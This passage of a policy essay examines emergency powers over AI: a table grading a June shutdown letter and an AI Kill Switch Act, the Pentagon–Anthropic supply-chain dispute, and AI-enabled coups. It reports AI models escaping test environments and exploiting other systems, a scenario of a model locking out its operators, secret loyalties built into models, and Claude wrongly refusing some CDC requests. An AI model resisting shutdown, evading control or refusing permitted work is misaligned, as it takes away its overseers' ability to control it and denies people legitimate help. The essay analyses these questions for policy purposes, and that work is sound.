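
| Working part | Test | June letter | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Rossiter 1: the state needs it to survive | Fails | Fails: some incidents need involve no harm |
| Declaration | Rossiter 2: the holder does not decide that it begins | Fails | Fails: the secretary only has to consult |
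| Declaration | Ackerman: an attack has already happened | Fails: no known harm | Partly passes: an incident must have happened, but it can be harmless |
| Appointment | Rossiter 7: those in charge represent all loyal groups | Fails: one cabinet member | Fails: one cabinet member, after consulting two officials |
| Scope | Rossiter 4: a basis in law | Doubtful | Passes, if Congress enacts it |
| Scope | Rossiter 5: no more than the crisis requires | Fails: every foreigner, for any use | Passes on paper: action must be proportionate |
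| Scope | Rossiter 6: temporary in character and effect | Partly passes: Anthropic's commitments cover future models | Partly passes: the company keeps the weights, but has no right to restart |
| Ending | Rossiter 3: arrangements for ending from the start | Fails | Fails |
| Ending | Rossiter 9: the holder does not decide that it ends | Fails | Mostly fails: only a court can overrule the secretary |
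| Ending | Rossiter 10: does not outlast the crisis | Disputed: 18 days, but perhaps no crisis | Fails: no rule |
| Ending | Rossiter 11: a return to the earlier condition | Partly passes: access returned, with new commitments | Fails: no rule |
| Ending | Ackerman: a vote after a week, then larger majorities | Fails | Fails |
| Later judgement | Rossiter 8: officials answer for what they did | Mostly fails: a secret letter, then a customer's lawsuit | Partly passes: court review and a report to Congress |
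| Later judgement | Ackerman: compensation for the innocent | Fails | Fails |

Some of these failures matter little. Rossiter wrote his first test, which requires a danger to the state, for governments that take control of much of a country's life. Nobody thinks officials must meet it before they can recall a faulty car. Test 7 is also demanding for an order to a single company.

The failures on tests 2, 3 and 9 are more serious because they leave one official to decide when a shutdown starts and stops. The bill improves on the letter in its legal basis, limits on scope and provision for later judgement, but it does almost nothing about how a shutdown ends. This is strange, because an end date is among the easiest safeguards to write, and the June controls had shown how much a company will concede to get its product back.

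### Why a government might need the power

The best argument for a statute is what happened in June, when the government had no law designed for a dangerous AI model and so used an export law, much as Machiavelli would have expected. The result was a ban on foreigners, although the problem had little to do with nationality.

Emergencies also seem more likely than they did a few years ago. Newsom's office counted dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. The company that causes such an incident usually has the best chance of stopping it, but it loses money every hour its product is off. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their systems.

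*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting off its electricity. Backup generators might also keep the system running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed.

A shutdown is also easier to undo than most emergency measures. A company that has kept the weights can restart its model, while someone held in Belmarsh for three years can't get that time back. The company still can't recover the lost business or make customers trust the service again.

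Even so, a new power may make officials too ready to see emergencies. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of AI could normalise such powers before any emergency has happened. This is a stronger reason for a narrow trigger than for having no statute, since Lutnick acted without one.

### Stopping, commanding and choosing between firms

The power to shut down an AI system is much narrower than the powers of a Roman dictator or a wartime cabinet. An official who can only switch off a model cannot use that power to spy on people or imprison them. This removes some of the usual reasons to fear emergency rule, because the official has less to gain by keeping the power.

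The power to shut down a model can become a power to command the company if the official also sets the terms for switching the model back on. Anthropic's commitments covered models it had not yet built. They may have been sensible, but no statute listed them, and a company with its main product offline was in a poor position to refuse. A law could prevent this by allowing only conditions that deal with the incident.

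A shutdown also helps the company's competitors. While Fable 5 was off, customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which according to Anthropic could do everything the Amazon researchers had shown. The government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this led people to ask whether officials were targeting the company, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by publicly celebrating the letter. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed in September that the department still classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

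The evidence for favouritism is mixed, though. Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, in late June at the government's request. Lutnick also lifted the controls within three weeks. But a company that loses its product for even a few days should be able to find out whether officials apply the same standard to its rivals, and that is almost impossible when the order comes in a secret letter to one firm.

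### An incident of hours and an order of months

An AI system that attacks other computers may do most of its damage in a few hours, long before Congress could vote to stop it. Under Ackerman's plan, the president acts first, so the initial response does not have to wait for a vote.

A worse problem is that the bill gives a company up to fifteen days to report a covered incident after learning of it. The secretary could therefore have no information to act on for two weeks, even though the power is meant for use within minutes.

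*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes safety systems in refineries and chemical plants that halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions. Engineers decide in advance what counts as dangerous, so the shutdown doesn't have to wait for anyone to declare an emergency. Some AI shutdowns could be triggered the same way, for instance when a system tries to copy its own weights. This would not work for a model with a goal that its developer did not intend, because no instrument can measure whether a model has such a goal.

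An order to the company may also be useless by the time it arrives. In *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe a scenario in which an AI system has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its operators. They think such stories make for bad policy and that a compulsory kill switch would do more harm than good. Their scenario shows a limit of the bill, because a fine of $20 million a day cannot make a company shut down a system it no longer controls. It is a weaker objection to the other half of the bill, which requires a reliable means of shutdown in advance. Colgan and colleagues make the related criticism that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

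Ackerman's votes are better suited to the months after an incident. If they had applied to the June controls, a majority in each chamber would have had to approve them by 19 June. Later votes would have required 60 per cent on 19 August, 70 per cent in October and 80 per cent in December. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, so only the first vote would have taken place, when most legislators knew very little about the jailbreak.

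In that case the rule could also do harm. If a vote fails, the power lapses, so 21 senators could eventually let a dangerous model return to service. Ackerman could accept that risk because the police still have their ordinary powers, but the federal government has few such powers over AI models. Keeping the order in place too long would also do less harm than in Ackerman's case, because customers would lose a tool but nobody would go to prison.

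Each order could instead lapse after a week or two unless a court, or a technical body outside the secretary's control, confirms that the danger remains. This keeps the most useful part of Ackerman's idea, that an emergency ends unless someone acts to extend it. It also means hundreds of legislators don't have to judge a question about software.

### Evidence that few people can check

People in Seoul could see soldiers outside the National Assembly, but very few people could judge whether the Fable 5 jailbreak was dangerous, and most of them worked for Amazon, Anthropic or the government. Anthropic complained on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and the public had two confident summaries that contradicted each other.

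There was also no agreed standard to apply. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If officials had to publish such a score, an order would be much easier to challenge. But the companies drafting the standard make some of the models it would apply to.

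The government has its own experts. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, specialists in Lutnick's own department thought well of the safeguards he had acted against. Whether such specialists could say so publicly would matter a great deal in a crisis.

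The independence of the government's AI testers is now in doubt. In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that staff who test AI models for the government had been told to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) said that the division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) had found that many details of the government's new process for advanced models were confidential. An administration that controls both the shutdown order and the tests can make its own claims very hard to dispute.

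*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier 2026) argues that lawmakers have not made clear who should use a kill switch, what it would turn off, or when its use would be justified. Better drafting could settle who uses the switch and what it turns off, but whether its use is justified depends on evidence. Ackerman's committees would help with that question because opposition members would see every document before a vote, though they would need technical staff to understand the documents.

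California has begun to create another group of people who could check AI systems. One law signed by Governor Newsom sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess them, and another creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In a dispute like the one in June, a court could ask such an auditor to repeat the Amazon researchers' test.

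## Emergency rule carried out by AI: what the models assume about people

A government has much more to gain from using AI systems to carry out its orders than an official has from switching one off, if that is all the official can do. The government may then need fewer people to cooperate, and needing their cooperation has so far restrained emergency rulers.

Roman dictators stepped down partly because the other magistrates had no reason to obey a man who overstayed his term. Gross expects an official who breaks the law to face the public afterwards. Both models require that other people can still hold the person in power to account. That depends on conditions the older theorists could mostly take for granted: carrying out an order takes many people, those people can refuse, officials outside the executive can find out what is going on, and the extra capacity a government builds up in a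 crisis shrinks when the crisis ends.

### Orders that need many people

Heller came close to stating the first assumption when he argued against Schmitt that soldiers and clerks obey a president because they recognise his office. Rossiter also relied on it, since conscription and price controls require a huge staff, which one man would find hard to use for his own ends.

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI is removing this restraint in the United States. The title refers to the theory that the Constitution gives the president complete control of the executive branch. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks such control has always been impossible in practice. A president can follow perhaps thirty issues closely. Nearly three million employees handle the rest, and they may delay, misread their instructions or never learn what the president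 wants. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo and draft rule against his likely wishes, even on subjects he has never thought about.

Governments already use AI for some work that people used to do. Project Maven, a military programme for analysing video, lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation, and later used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same tools could screen for loyalty. They probably could, but sorting replies to one email is much simpler than running a department.

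Maven also replaced analysts rather than soldiers. AI reduces the need for people most where an emergency measure already consists of changing records, such as freezing bank accounts, cancelling visas or adding names to a watch list. It reduces that need less for detention of the kind Ackerman discusses, which still requires guards.

Automation also changes how much power an old law grants. Rozenshtein points out that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would pursue only the serious cases. Emergency powers rest on similar assumptions. When a few hundred police officers enforce a curfew on foot, most people who break it go unpunished, but with facial recognition cameras the police could fine nearly all of them. A legislature that copies the wording of an old curfew law may therefore grant much more power than the original legislature did.

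### People who can refuse

Posner and Vermeule's argument depends heavily on the second assumption. In their account, politics constrains the president, and between elections that constraint often comes from officials who threaten to resign or soldiers who carry out orders half-heartedly, as soldiers did in Seoul.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask what happens when a ruler no longer needs the soldiers and civil servants on whom even dictators now rely. They consider future AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they identify three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear neutral. A few people could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. Forethought, the research group that published the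 report, lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies among the most likely plotters, and thinks such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

The first danger is the most relevant to emergency rule, because a president could lawfully acquire a loyal AI workforce, as an efficiency measure or in response to an attack, long before misusing it. Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* noted that someone who seizes power through AI also has a new weakness, because they have to trust the AI and have few people left to control it with. The ruler would depend less on soldiers and more on the system and whoever trained it. That raises the question of whether an AI company can refuse orders in the soldiers' place.

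### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms always barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first consider these limits a security risk. While the limits were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

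That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told him that the concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The court noted that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

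Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on two statutes with different routes of appeal, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a hearing first. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose penalties this broad.

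On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also rejected the retaliation claim. The judges observe, in the extract printed in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when the company turned down a contract term.

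Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and concluded that it requires deception, but Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted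 that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

Although nobody declared an emergency, the government relied on the usual arguments for one. The Pentagon claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that the 2018 law requires. The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic was able to respond later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the same court declined to suspend the designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict.

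### Whether a supplier's refusal can replace a soldier's

Unlike the soldiers outside the National Assembly in Seoul, who could see what their orders meant, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked its models to do. According to evidence in the California case that the government did not rebut, the company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Its two limits existed only in a contract, and Anthropic might never have found out if an officer had ignored them.

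Anthropic could instead train the next version of Claude to refuse. Claude would then refuse at the moment of use, as a soldier does, and the company would not need to see how it was being used. But the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's ability to train Claude this way as the supply chain risk. According to the majority opinion, quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security work. So contractual limits are hard to enforce, and under the ruling the government can have grounds to remove a supplier that builds limits into the model itself.

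A supplier is also easier to replace than an army. By September, the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A move that takes about seven months is far too slow for a president who wants something done immediately. But an administration that plans ahead can avoid the delay by choosing, before any crisis, a supplier that has agreed to everything.

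The government's best argument is that a soldier has a duty to refuse unlawful orders, whereas Anthropic refused uses that might be lawful. An elected government has a much better claim than a company to decide which lawful things its army does, and a different company might refuse for worse reasons. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private firms, makes military decisions. The argument is strong for ordinary purchasing but weaker in an emergency, because "all lawful uses" then means whatever the executive's lawyers say is lawful, at least until a court disagrees.

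Because Anthropic refused, the public learned before any crisis which uses the government wanted to keep open. A soldier's refusal seldom has this effect. Gross's model depends on the public having this sort of information, although he expected the official to provide it.

### Finding out what happened

Nearly every model depends on outsiders being able to learn the facts. Ackerman's committees have to see the documents, Dyzenhaus's judges have to examine the government's reasons, and Gross's public has to hear officials admit what they did.

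In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), an interview about her book of the same name, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes two obstacles: an outer box of official secrecy and, inside it, an AI system whose designers cannot fully explain how it reached a result. Congress can summon a treasury secretary and keep asking questions until the answers make sense, but an AI system's explanation may be invented, and nobody can easily tell.

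Secrecy has always been a problem for these models, but the opacity of AI systems is a new one. Ackerman's opposition members could read every document and still not find out why a system had put a particular man on a detention list. An official who followed the system's advice could admit to Gross's public what was done, but might not know why the system had advised it.

Rozenshtein replied in the interview that people are black boxes too, and often give false reasons for what they do without knowing it. Outsiders can also learn a good deal about a system without understanding how it works. An auditor could borrow the Belmarsh judges' method and test whether a system's results change between cases that differ only in nationality. But the auditor needs access to the system, and in national security the government decides who gets it, so the outer box is probably the more serious obstacle.

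Opacity can also help the government's case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. She and a colleague suggested that the model's unpredictability, together with distrust of its supplier, justified treating it as a risk. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of that type, so the judges' reasoning would also apply to whichever model replaced it.

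Deeks expects little from the courts. Borrowing from the law on covert action, she would require the president to approve the riskiest uses of AI personally, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then inform Congress. Congress could also ask officials to explain a system's choices, which would give them a reason to buy systems whose choices can be explained. It could cut off money for a system that kept making mistakes. She concedes that Congress may not want to, because fear of falling behind China is widespread in both parties.

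She also counts on whistleblowers inside the companies. But a programme that needs 20 people instead of 2,000 has fewer possible whistleblowers, so it is easier to keep secret.

### Capacity that stays after the crisis

Cincinnatus's soldiers went back to their farms. Rossiter's last two tests are that emergency rule ends with the crisis and that government then returns to normal. Both are easier to meet when the extra capacity comes from people who want to go home and who must be fed and paid.

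Rozenshtein imagines a foreign attack on the power grid. Within hours the government uses AI to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The danger passes in two days, but the monitoring continues and is already in place when the next emergency begins. He contrasts this with earlier emergencies, which he calls rare and limited in time. He overstates the contrast, since many old American emergencies are still in force.

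AI mainly lowers the cost of maintaining the capacity for emergency rule. A parliament can disband an army by no longer paying it, but a monitoring system is cheap to run once built. Officials can switch it off after losing a vote and turn it back on after the next attack.

Ackerman's escalator would end the legal authority for such a system on a known date and free the detainees. There is no equivalent step for a model trained on a year of emergency surveillance, which can retain much of what it learned even after officials delete the records. A rule for ending emergency uses of AI would have to require deleting both the data and any model trained on it, and let someone outside the executive verify the deletion. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires a company to preserve its model.

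### Who decides when a system assesses the threat

Rozenshtein also suggests that the president's own AI systems may soon help determine what counts as an emergency. In his scenario, a foreign AI probes the control systems of the eastern power grid at 3.47 a.m. Within milliseconds, an American military system estimates a 99.7 per cent probability that an attack will follow. It selects a counterattack that officials have authorised in advance for such cases, and three minutes after the first probe, foreign air defences are offline. An officer learns of this at 3.51, and the president hears about it at breakfast.

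Schmitt's sovereign decides where no rule settles the matter. A system that strikes whenever its estimate passes a threshold is applying a rule, so it is not sovereign in his sense. Somebody made the real decision earlier, by choosing the threshold and delegating the authority. That person may have been a fairly junior officer or a contractor, and may not have thought of it as a decision about war.

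In a slower and harder case, a system reports that an attack is imminent and a president signs the declaration of emergency. The president is legally responsible, but whether he decided anything depends on whether he could have rejected the report, and on what grounds. A probability of 99.7 per cent is difficult to check when there have been very few attacks on power grids, whereas anyone can test a weather forecaster's figures against thousands of past days. A president who cannot test the estimate and fears being blamed for ignoring it will nearly always sign. His signature then resembles a proclamation under Canada's War Measures Act, whose grounds no court could examine.

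For Schmitt, the sovereign is whoever can in fact suspend the law. By that standard, the official who signs an emergency declaration remains sovereign only if he can question and overrule the system's assessment. Otherwise, some of his power has passed to the people who build and adjust the system. But a president who controls the settings can have them changed until the system reports the danger he wants, then present his own choice as a technical result.

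Ackerman's requirement of an actual attack guards against much of this, since people can see physical destruction without relying on a model. It works less well for cyberattacks, where it may be unclear who was responsible even when the damage is obvious. Deeks's proposal also helps. A president has no time to decide once a system that acts in milliseconds is in service, so the president's signature matters when someone asks to deploy it.

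### What could keep the old restraints working

The response to Trump's order that agencies drop Claude suggests that once agencies share a program that can run a department, one order could change how all of them behave within days. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the week. But removing a program is far easier than building one that can run a department. Governments are also slow to change, which is one reason for calm. Deeks thinks the State, Treasury and Justice departments are well behind the Pentagon in using AI, and the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days just to remove one supplier.

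Slow adoption of AI would protect people only if the dangerous agencies were the slow ones and legislators used the delay to write rules. But Deeks expects the military and the intelligence services to adopt high-risk systems first, and legislators are also slow to act.

AI could also help the overseers. A committee with a good model could read every order issued in an emergency and identify those with no legal basis, which no staff of ordinary size could do in time. Rozenshtein proposes an inspector general for AI with access to classified systems, more technical staff for Congress and independent experts for the courts. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their most advanced systems with several institutions, so that no small group has sole access to them.

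This would work only if the overseers received the records, the executive did not control the models used to read them, and the overseers were willing to act. Rozenshtein admits that a legislature may understand a system well and still defer to the president. A president can also veto the law that creates the inspector.

The most ambitious idea is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. Such a system would not be tired, afraid or out for revenge, so it might follow the law better than a young soldier would. A requirement to refuse could also apply to every copy of every model the government buys, while one supplier's refusal would cover only its own models.

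The difficulty is translating the law into code. Deeks describes an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who divided 52 programmers into three groups and asked them to write software that enforces a speed limit. One group was to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, their programs issued very different numbers of tickets, because the programmers had to decide questions such as whether three seconds of speeding counts as a violation.

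Emergency law is much less settled than a speed limit. In April 1861 a law-following system would probably have refused to help Lincoln suspend habeas corpus. It would also have refused to help evacuate the town below the dam. Wrong refusals already happen on a small scale. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

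A short list of clear prohibitions would avoid most of these disputes. A system would not need a general theory of emergency power to refuse, for instance, to help keep legislators out of their chamber or detain anyone past a date set by a court. An independent auditor would have to check the system for secret loyalties and confirm that officials had not retrained it. The system would also need to report each refusal to someone other than the person who gave the order, because that person could otherwise reword the request until the system complied.

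The government would also have to be unable to avoid the list by buying from another supplier. Davidson and colleagues recommend that it obtain AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That would help against a secret loyalty in one company's model, but not against a president who chooses the most obedient supplier. While the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a company that builds in refusals on its own initiative also risks exclusion. Congress would therefore have to require the same refusals of every supplier by statute, before a president has come to rely on systems without them.
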